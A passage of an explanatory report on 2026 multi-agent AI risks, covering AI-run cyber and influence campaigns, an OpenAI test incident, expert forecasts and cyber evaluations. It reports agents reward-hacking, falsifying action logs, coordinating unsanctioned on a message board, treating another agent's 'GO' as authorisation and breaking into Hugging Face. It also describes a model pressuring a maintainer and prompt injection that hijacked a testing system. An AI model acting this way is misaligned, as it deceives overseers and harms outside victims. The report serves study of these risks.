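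| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 targets; the group broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency | A lead agent divided work among many sub-agents; 13 other agents collected documents on a schedule |
| GTG-20006, a spy group that Anthropic links to Russia | More than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Some agents monitored the group's tools, and agents rebuilt any tool that stopped being useful |
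| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | One affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company | Agents did nearly all of that affiliate's work |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Agents searched for weaknesses in parallel; the system retested their findings and combined them |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist working alone | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Sub-agents explored targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models |

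The agents in these operations interacted mainly by receiving tasks and returning results. The operators of GTG-10007 ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", but a lead agent assigned the work, so these were not swarms in the strict sense. The 13 agents that collected documents were even less like a swarm, because each could do its job on schedule without the others.

GTG-50020 also hijacked an agent system that belonged to someone else. The attacker fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the company's access keys for several AI models. The attacker's own agents used the stolen keys to continue their work. The attacker's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

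When people run many agents on stolen keys, the victim pays for the computing and appears to be the source of the activity. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist behind GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

That campaign is probably the best evidence in the collection that agents can replace a team of people. The activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one political campaigning platform. The activist then combined stolen material with older leaks, amounting to tens of millions of rows of data, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement. According to Anthropic, campaigns of this kind would have required many skilled operators only a year earlier. The investigators who made that judgement are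 experienced, but they had no comparable activist working without AI to compare this one with.

People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating an AI's autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. In the GTG-20006 case, for example, a person made each targeting decision, and the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

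The attacks relied on stolen credentials, unpatched equipment, exposed services and deceptive messages, and none depended on an entirely new technique. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Individual cases show what attackers can do, but not whether attacks are becoming more common. For most of 2026 there was little sign that they were. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts were seeing more flaws discovered, but not yet a matching rise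 in their use.

Three weeks later, on November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were taking AI tools designed to test an organisation's defences and running them on cheap open models or through illegally resold access to other models. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

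The two November statements could both be true. Victims may take weeks to discover and report an attack. AI-assisted attacks could also increase without much change in the total number of attacks, if attackers who used to work by hand switched to AI. Without a figure for either effect, it is hard to tell how much of the rise consists of attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the agents searched faster and more thoroughly, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run. They also generated a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders could easily detect them, although the agency warned that this might not last. It thought that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

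Figures from Japan suggest a sharper increase. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under 7 a day. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count includes all unauthorised access, whether or not the attacker used AI. A single intrusion at a company that serves many others can also lead to many reports.

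On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*, 2026). Martin mentions an earlier alert in which the FBI said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the AI attack tool that the NCSC considered most prominent.

None of these three sources shows that agents were interacting. The NCSC describes automated software that works through known weaknesses quickly and persistently. The Japanese figures count breaches without showing how the attackers worked, and the FBI's warning concerns the use of AI in general. However, one of the tools the NCSC named also appears in Anthropic's account of multi-agent operations, so an attack that looks like a single program from outside may involve several agents handing work to one another. The difference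 may matter little to a victim, but it could determine whether a developer can notice the attack by monitoring one agent at a time.

### Influence operations

A swarm might be more useful for manipulating opinion than for breaking into computers, because people are persuaded partly by the number of apparently independent voices. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) predicts groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities over time and coordinate covertly. With little human supervision, they would join online communities, vary what they say, and learn continuously from people's reactions.

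Traditional networks of fake accounts often post the same text repeatedly, which makes them fairly easy to spot. In the predicted swarms, each persona could make a different argument in its own style and pass whatever worked on to the others. Readers might then conclude that most people in their community share a view that hardly anyone holds. The researchers also worry about mass harassment, attempts to discourage people from voting, and false material that ends up in the training data of future AI models.

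Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it disrupted, and several have some of these features. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites with matching social media accounts, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Despite its size, the operation was centrally controlled. On one day, its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which is consistent with a shared schedule. A platform aimed at Malaysian elections managed about a thousand fake accounts and let its operators set the number of artificial views for each target.

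One person in Bangladesh automated much more of the work. One program generated fake news in fixed batches, and another queued videos for publication. The operation produced at least 300 false stories, aimed partly at rural viewers with limited literacy. The programs needed little supervision, but Anthropic describes no agents that discussed their plans or changed them in response to readers.

The operation closest to the prediction targeted Iranians, and Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. Its operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know about the impersonation. They also used the agent to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. This may have put people in danger, and it resembles the infiltration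 that Schroeder and colleagues describe. But human managers and a committee reviewed the content, and the operation used one shared agent platform instead of personas that coordinated among themselves.

In some operations, the people who produced content all worked from the same files of instructions, so they never had to communicate or even know about each other. They interacted indirectly, as agents that share a codebase do. This lets an operation grow without much management, but the person who writes the files is the one coordinating the work.

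Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. Anthropic rates reach on a six-category scale, where Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform. It put both the French and Malaysian networks in Category Two. The highest rating it gave was Category Four, for a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast its material daily on an FM radio station. The station already had its audience, so the size of that audience is weak evidence about the power of AI.

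Therefore, none of the nine operations was a swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues predict. This is only modest evidence that such swarms do not exist. Anthropic can see how people use its own models, but not a network that runs on open-weight models. It also stopped some operations before they could find an audience. And a successful swarm would look like ordinary people expressing their opinions, so investigators are more likely to find the clumsy ones.

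### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The largest recorded case of agents coordinating an attack had no malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Instead, hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

The conditions of the test made this more likely. The test was meant to measure the models' maximum capability, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted. When OpenAI first described the incident, it said the models had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than its public models to refuse hacking requests. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

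OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the tests lacked many of the protections on its public products. The company had systems that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but these "did not run" on the tests. Anderson's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, goes further, saying that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring. The difference matters because switching off monitoring is a different mistake from never extending it to internal tests. In both accounts, no system monitored the agents' reasoning while they planned the attack.

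There had been earlier signs during training in May, when agents began leaving messages for one another in software that many of them shared, and some found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May. A monitoring tool produced another alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 4, the agents' activity caused the shared software to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were.

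By July 8 the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found in about 1,300 records of agents' activity. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, so many agents on the board helped others cheat but did not attack the company.

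The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they had read public documents suggesting that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked largely to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, but the version OpenAI was using did not check for cheating.

Impossible or nearly impossible tasks contributed to the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents would have had much less reason to look for help if they could have reported failure and stopped.

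OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and copied a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16 but did not know the cause. OpenAI received the alert that led to its investigation on July 19, eight days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and later paused some of its training.

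The messages show that some agents looked for flaws, others searched for credentials, and others handled communication. A few ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded. When one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy some data, they waited. Some agents also falsified records of their actions, although the examples Greenblatt describes were easy to notice.

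In one exchange, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents that inherited unsafe work.

The agents' behaviour varied. Some read the board, noted that the activity was unethical and left. Others rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also got in one another's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

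OpenAI attributes the incident to four kinds of misaligned behaviour. The agents found unintended ways to get a high score (reward hacking), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training its models to work in teams.

Anderson points out that it is unclear how much the group corrupted its members. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving. He also writes that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the swarm, but OpenAI's account, published the same day, includes agents that tried to stop at least one transfer.

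OpenAI has tested whether its usual protections would have helped. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This second finding needs some caution because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve that monitoring. METR and Redwood Research did not check either result. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour, but not the safeguards or the full extent of the damage.

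### Other incidents involving coordinating agents

OpenAI's agents had also been communicating on public websites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Reuters reported in early September that thousands of agents, which researchers believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Other researchers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) described a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents had edited nearly 30 times. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

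The totals varied as the search continued. The Express Tribune (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, said one researcher had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. The Tribune described the activity as closer to spam than to hacking. Researchers often had to identify agents by their unusual names and repeated phrases, so they may have missed some and wrongly included others.

In other cases the agents did break in. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* that Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, had linked OpenAI's agents to attacks on an Australian government website and on Data USA, a site that presents American public data. In the Australian case, the agents were answering questions about the country in an internal test. When they could not find the answers in public sources, they obtained unpublished health statistics, but no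 patient data. Transluce also found an attack on a digital library at the University of New Mexico, but could not establish whose agents were responsible.

Another company's model has behaved similarly, which suggests that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Anderson describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real open-source software and pressured its maintainer to accept malicious code. Instances of the model in separate runs, which were supposed to be independent, also coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created.

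The institute announced these findings in early August. Anderson regards the case as less serious than the one at OpenAI. He does not give the number of agents or say whether the institute had reduced the model's refusals, and these omissions weaken the evidence that Mythos 5 coordinates readily. He suspects that training agents to work in teams contributed to both incidents, but notes that nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that it trains its models the way OpenAI does.

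Martin reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most of that summer's cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A single agent can do this, so an escape from a test is not in itself evidence of a multi-agent problem.

### What a malicious person could command

The accidents show abilities that a malicious person could try to use. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others within hours. Agents specialised without anyone assigning them roles, and the group kept going for days, even though each agent had a separate task. They also found and combined previously unknown flaws, whereas the attacks in Anthropic's misuse cases were mostly familiar. OpenAI warns that others may deliberately use similar abilities as they become more widely available.

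A person directing such a group might also achieve more than the group did by accident. The agents spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores, and some obstructed others. Someone with a clear objective could have given them a useful target and settled their disputes. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people had to approve each important step. The agent that continued after reading "GO" had accepted another agent's approval, so future attackers may be able to delegate these approvals too.

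But the incident is not a direct measure of what a criminal could do in 2026. The main model was not available to the public, and OpenAI paid for the very large amounts of computing used by the agents most responsible for the attack. Those agents were also conspicuous, and they crashed the software they depended on. A criminal would need a comparable model and a way to cover the bill for running it, perhaps by using stolen access keys. On a hosted model, the criminal would also face refusals, monitoring and the risk of losing the account.

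These obstacles are weaker for anyone who runs an open-weight model. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured came from the software and instructions it places around ChatGPT, and someone running a model on their own computers does not have to use them. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

A malicious person might be able to direct agents that belong to someone else. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents and could not easily verify who had written a message. OpenAI does not describe any outsider giving the agents orders during the Hugging Face incident, when their message board was inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. If agents used a public wiki instead, anyone who could edit the page could send them messages.

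## Is the risk new, and can it be foreseen?

In February 2025, seventeen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of AI agents would create risks that differ from those of a single agent. Whether later events proved them right depends on what counts as a new risk and how precise a warning must be to deserve credit.

### The case that the risk is new

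Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when three copies of a model sabotaged one another over a program each had to rewrite. Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as Anthropic's price-setting agents did.

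They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The table gives an example of each factor, and most of the examples are from 2026.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may deceive one another | One lying scout made another agent's decisions worse |
| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their connections alter the whole group | A harmful instruction passed through a chain of assistants |
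| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Claude formed cartels in a simulated business |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | A booking agent and a pricing agent could drive up a hotel's prices |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises or tell whom to trust | An agent took another's "GO" as permission |
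| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that its parts lack | Two agents could together leak card numbers that neither could leak alone |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new kinds of attack and weakness | An attacker hijacked a company's automated testing system |

The cartel example comes from Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the test. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this safety training combined with other training aimed at running a business. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

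None of the seven factors is specific to AI. Companies also hide information and struggle to make promises that others believe. Hammond and colleagues argue that the same factors produce different problems because AI agents differ from people and companies. For example, software is easy to copy, so a developer can pay once to train a model and then run millions of instances. Their best reason for treating the risk as separate from the risks of individual agents is that making every agent loyal to its owner would not prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

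Anderson argued in August 2026 that events had borne out the warnings. He cited the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the Hugging Face incident and the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer. He works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the 2025 report, so he is judging his own employer's forecast.

Anderson's most interesting argument is that many agents could go wrong at the same time. OpenAI's agents seem to have been motivated by a high score, which became dangerous under particular conditions. This is a narrower motive than in many older accounts of dangerous AI, where an agent secretly pursues one goal in every situation. Many copies misbehaved because many faced those conditions. Anderson expects that something in a shared environment, such as a developer's main code repository, could set off a similar "sudden turn" among all the agents that use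 it. Evidence that a model has no consistent long-term goal would then offer little reassurance.

### The case for familiar controls

Many security specialists think the main response to the incidents should be better use of existing controls. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected some of their views in September. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously, but rejected the argument that an AI that can hack anything will control everything and then kill everyone. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, said companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour.

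The Hugging Face incident gives this view considerable support. OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning. When the company repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the main model was far less likely to compromise infrastructure. A control that keeps an agent off the internet also works even if no one understands how groups of agents behave.

Anderson replies that many controls do not carry over from one agent to a group. As far as he knows, every monitoring arrangement in use examines the work of individual agents. He also doubts that developers can solve the problem by adding another AI model to grade agents during training. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, the agents may learn to do it more subtly or collude to hide it from the grader. Limits on permissions avoid this difficulty, but they work only if someone knows which combinations of permissions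 are dangerous and controls all the agents involved. Hartman himself accepts that controls somewhat reduce capability and speed.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, objected more narrowly to a former Anthropic employee's claim that people could not unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. He said that Anthropic's most capable models need specialised machines, in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. He put the chance of such a model running "in the wild" at zero.

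This is a strong reply to the claim about self-copying, but it does not cover the recorded cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own computers. Several criminals used stolen keys to run models that stayed on the developers' servers. Smaller open-weight models also need much less equipment.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The specialists mostly reject the claim that catastrophe is inevitable, and Hammond and colleagues' argument about groups of agents does not depend on that claim. Johnson reports that the sceptics accept that AI poses "real, unique threats", and that some of them object to the lack of federal oversight and independent review. Better use of familiar controls would probably have stopped the worst recorded incident, but the same controls might not work when the agents belong to many different owners.

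### How much would have happened anyway?

A marginal-risk test replaces the general argument about novelty with a comparison. Let H stand for the amount of harm in each of three situations:

- H_people: skilled people use existing tools.
- H_separate: the same AI models work separately.
- H_group: the models work together.

The harm added by the whole system is then the sum of two parts:

H_group − H_people = (H_group − H_separate) + (H_separate − H_people)

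The first bracket is what interaction adds, and the second is what AI adds without it. As an invented example, suppose skilled people would have broken into two companies, separate agents into five and a coordinated group of agents into six. The marginal risk is four break-ins, but interaction accounts for only one of them. In a real case, investigators can observe only H_group and have to estimate the rest.

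In the GTG-1002 campaign, the models could probably have done much of the technical work separately, since the agents mostly received tasks and returned results. Without the software that connected them, people would have had to pass the results along and could have attacked fewer targets at once. According to Anderson, the multi-agent arrangement also helped the operators avoid Claude's safeguards, so a single agent given the whole job might have refused. Interaction therefore seems to have helped the attack, but nobody has published a comparison showing how much.

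Skilled people with existing tools could very likely have carried out this kind of espionage. The group relied mainly on common open-source tools, and only a handful of intrusions succeeded. It is unclear whether the group would have tried to attack about 30 organisations without AI. A state-sponsored group may be able to hire more hackers, in which case AI saved it money and perhaps changed little for the victims. The lone activist in Anthropic's later collection had no obvious way to hire a team. The same AI tools can therefore add much more harm when the user could not have hired people to do the work.

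The Hugging Face incident is better evidence that interaction between agents matters. Agents used flaws that others had found and shared, and Anderson thinks some agents might have failed without this help. However, when Anthropic's coordinating and independent agents searched the same code, both groups found about the same number of flaws per token. Anderson replies that coordination helps more in a real attack than in a search, because many agents can act before the defenders respond, and one agent can prompt another to look for a particular weakness and then combine it with one it has found itself.

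This is plausible, but the published evidence does not settle it. Single agents also broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, usually by simpler means, so some intrusion might have happened without the message board. The most useful experiment would be to repeat OpenAI's test many times, with communication blocked in half the runs. The repeat OpenAI described changed the model's software and instructions, so it does not isolate the effect of communication.

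No person wanted this attack, so without the agents there would have been no intrusion, and in that sense all the harm was additional. For misuse, the relevant comparison is with a capable human team that had decided to break into Hugging Face. Such teams do find unknown flaws and combine them, so people could have achieved the same result. But nobody has published an estimate of how many people it would have taken or how long they would have needed.

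### How good were the warnings?

The 2025 warnings identified the class of harm well, were uneven on how it would happen, and hardly ever gave a date.

Hammond and colleagues listed swarm attacks and large-scale social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) among the threats. In a paper the same year, Schroeder de Witt warned of rogue swarms that arise from misaligned objectives. The Hugging Face incident fits that description closely. Mythos 5 used social engineering when it pressured a maintainer, but not on a large scale.

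However, naming a broad class is an easy way to be right. The 2025 report's summary lists 33 instances of risk under its failure modes and factors. Suppose each had an independent 10% chance of occurring within 18 months. The chance that at least one would occur is:

1 − 0.9^33 ≈ 97%

A reader who looked back for matches would almost certainly find some, even if the list contained no special insight. Other items on the list have much less support so far. The recorded incidents include no military clash between AI agents, and the evidence that agents fix prices comes from simulations. The two warnings also aren't fully independent, since Schroeder de Witt contributed to the Hammond report.

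Schroeder de Witt had raised the possibility that harmful work could be divided among several AI systems, and the GTG-1002 campaign followed that general pattern in 2025. This was the best prediction of a route to harm. The route to Hugging Face was much harder to foresee. A category such as "swarm attacks" would not have helped OpenAI decide where to look, because it does not suggest that agents with separate tasks would leave messages in shared software or attack another company to learn how a test was scored.

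Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents would "soon" interact and that their use would spread "in the near future". Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign seven months later, which fits that wording, but the wording is vague enough that three years might have fitted too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more testable forecast in 2026, when he warned that within 6–12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could create a network of hijacked computers able to take over the whole internet. Johnson reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, how the network would survive or how it would escape law enforcement.

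Amodei named a class of risk and a date, so the forecast will be easy to check in 2027. He did not say how the risk would arise, which makes it hard to prepare for in the meantime.

Anderson proposes how the risk could develop but doesn't say when. He expects rogue swarms to develop more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to recruit others. Within a swarm, goals that lead agents to seek influence may spread best. And when operators shut swarms down, the most persistent ones survive.

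The Hugging Face incident offers mixed evidence, as he acknowledges. The agents mostly looked for others after getting stuck, and they built a new message board after losing the first. But they kept to the modest goal of doing well on the test.

Foreseeing the class of harm can still be useful, because it is enough to justify building tests. Hammond and colleagues asked for tests of whether agents in groups gain dangerous abilities such as manipulation or overriding safeguards. Eighteen months later, Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. He mentions only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The warning had apparently changed little about how developers tested their models.

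### Looking for routes with scenarios

Scenarios are one way to work out how a type of harm could come about. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, used them in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* to look for risks that could affect a large part of society. They were interested in emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its separate parts.

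The researchers first surveyed existing studies for examples and worked out which types of emergent behaviour could create systemic risks. They also devised a set of diagrams, called Agentology, to show how agents are connected. Then they described two settings in detail, an electricity network and a social welfare system, and looked for harmful patterns that could arise in each. Finally, they grouped the resulting risks.

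The risks examined in the electricity network were herding by trading agents, collusion without explicit agreement, chaotic markets and communication that emerges among the agents. As an example of herding, suppose 10,000 homes each have a battery run by an agent that starts charging at 5 kilowatts when the price falls below a set level. Each agent's rule is sensible, but if they all respond together, they add 50 megawatts of demand at once, and the price may jump. If they then all stop, it falls again. This problem is easier to notice in a drawing of 10,000 agents reading the same price than in an inspection of one battery.

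The welfare scenario concerns implicit social scoring, in which people end up with something like a score although nobody set out to build a scoring system. The scenario is useful alongside the security threats that dominate the recorded cases because its harm could build up slowly, without any obvious incident.

A scenario can show that a route is possible but not how likely it is, and Darius and colleagues define risk partly by probability. A scenario also depends on what its authors think to include. Darius and colleagues stress that risks differ between fields, so a scenario about electricity may reveal little about hospitals or software companies. And if emergent behaviour really cannot be deduced from the parts, a scenario on paper can only suggest what to test with real agents.

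Emergent communication shows both the value and the limits of such research. Darius and colleagues published their study in December 2025, and by May 2026 OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages that nobody had authorised. The study had identified an important part of how the risk develops, but it was set in an electricity network, so an AI developer would have had to realise that the same thing could happen on its own computers.

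### What 272 experts expected

Expert surveys can provide the probabilities that scenarios lack. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed all three.

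For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts. Experts rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

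The five risks ranked highest for severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, nor among the five that experts most often chose when asked for their three greatest concerns. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, experts put the chance of a multi-agent catastrophe at between 5% and 10%. Five other risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

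A middling rank is weak evidence that interaction matters little, because the categories overlap. An expert might count a catastrophic cyberattack by a swarm of AI systems under weapons and cyberattacks. One participant made a similar point, calling multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own, and thought proper controls on AI systems could prevent coordinated attacks. Another worried more about many cooperating systems than about the sudden rise of one very powerful system. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong.

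Averages hide some of this disagreement. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, an expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gives an average severity of 3, and so does one who puts 50 points on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about these extremes. The experts also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. The researchers think that whether companies that supply computing power are responsible for multi-agent risks is largely a question of values, which more data would not answer.

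The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The instructions may also have raised the percentages, because MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm. Different experts rated different risks, so a gap between two risks' percentages may partly reflect who rated them.

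One survey participant asked who could audit agents spread across several continents, and predicted that with 100 or 200 of them linked together, "no one would know what was going on". The prediction fits a later incident in which OpenAI took more than a week to start investigating about 1,200 agents that shared a message board inside its own systems. The survey's final round took place in the month that Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, and months before the other incidents, so the results cannot show whether those events changed anyone's mind.

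## How much time do fast development cycles leave for checks?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, 22 days after it first gave a version to an outside testing group. Models change only modestly in three weeks, even though the length of the software tasks they can complete has been doubling about every four months. But a good test can take five months to build and a law can take years, and models change a great deal in that time. The delay matters most for abilities that could do serious damage, such as hacking, for which some of the clearest measurements exist.

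### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. Completing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. No model completed it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a range of this kind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

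AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over this network in every completed run. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

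| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. An ordinary customer therefore could not simply buy this attack for $168.

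Success rates on a range can also make progress look more sudden than it is, because a model that gets stuck at one difficult step fails the whole run. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, uses 226 separate challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but much less abrupt than going from no successful runs to no failures.

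### How quickly models improve

METR measures progress on software tasks with a "time horizon". A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's chart showed the horizon doubling every four months before an update in November 2026. In the update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

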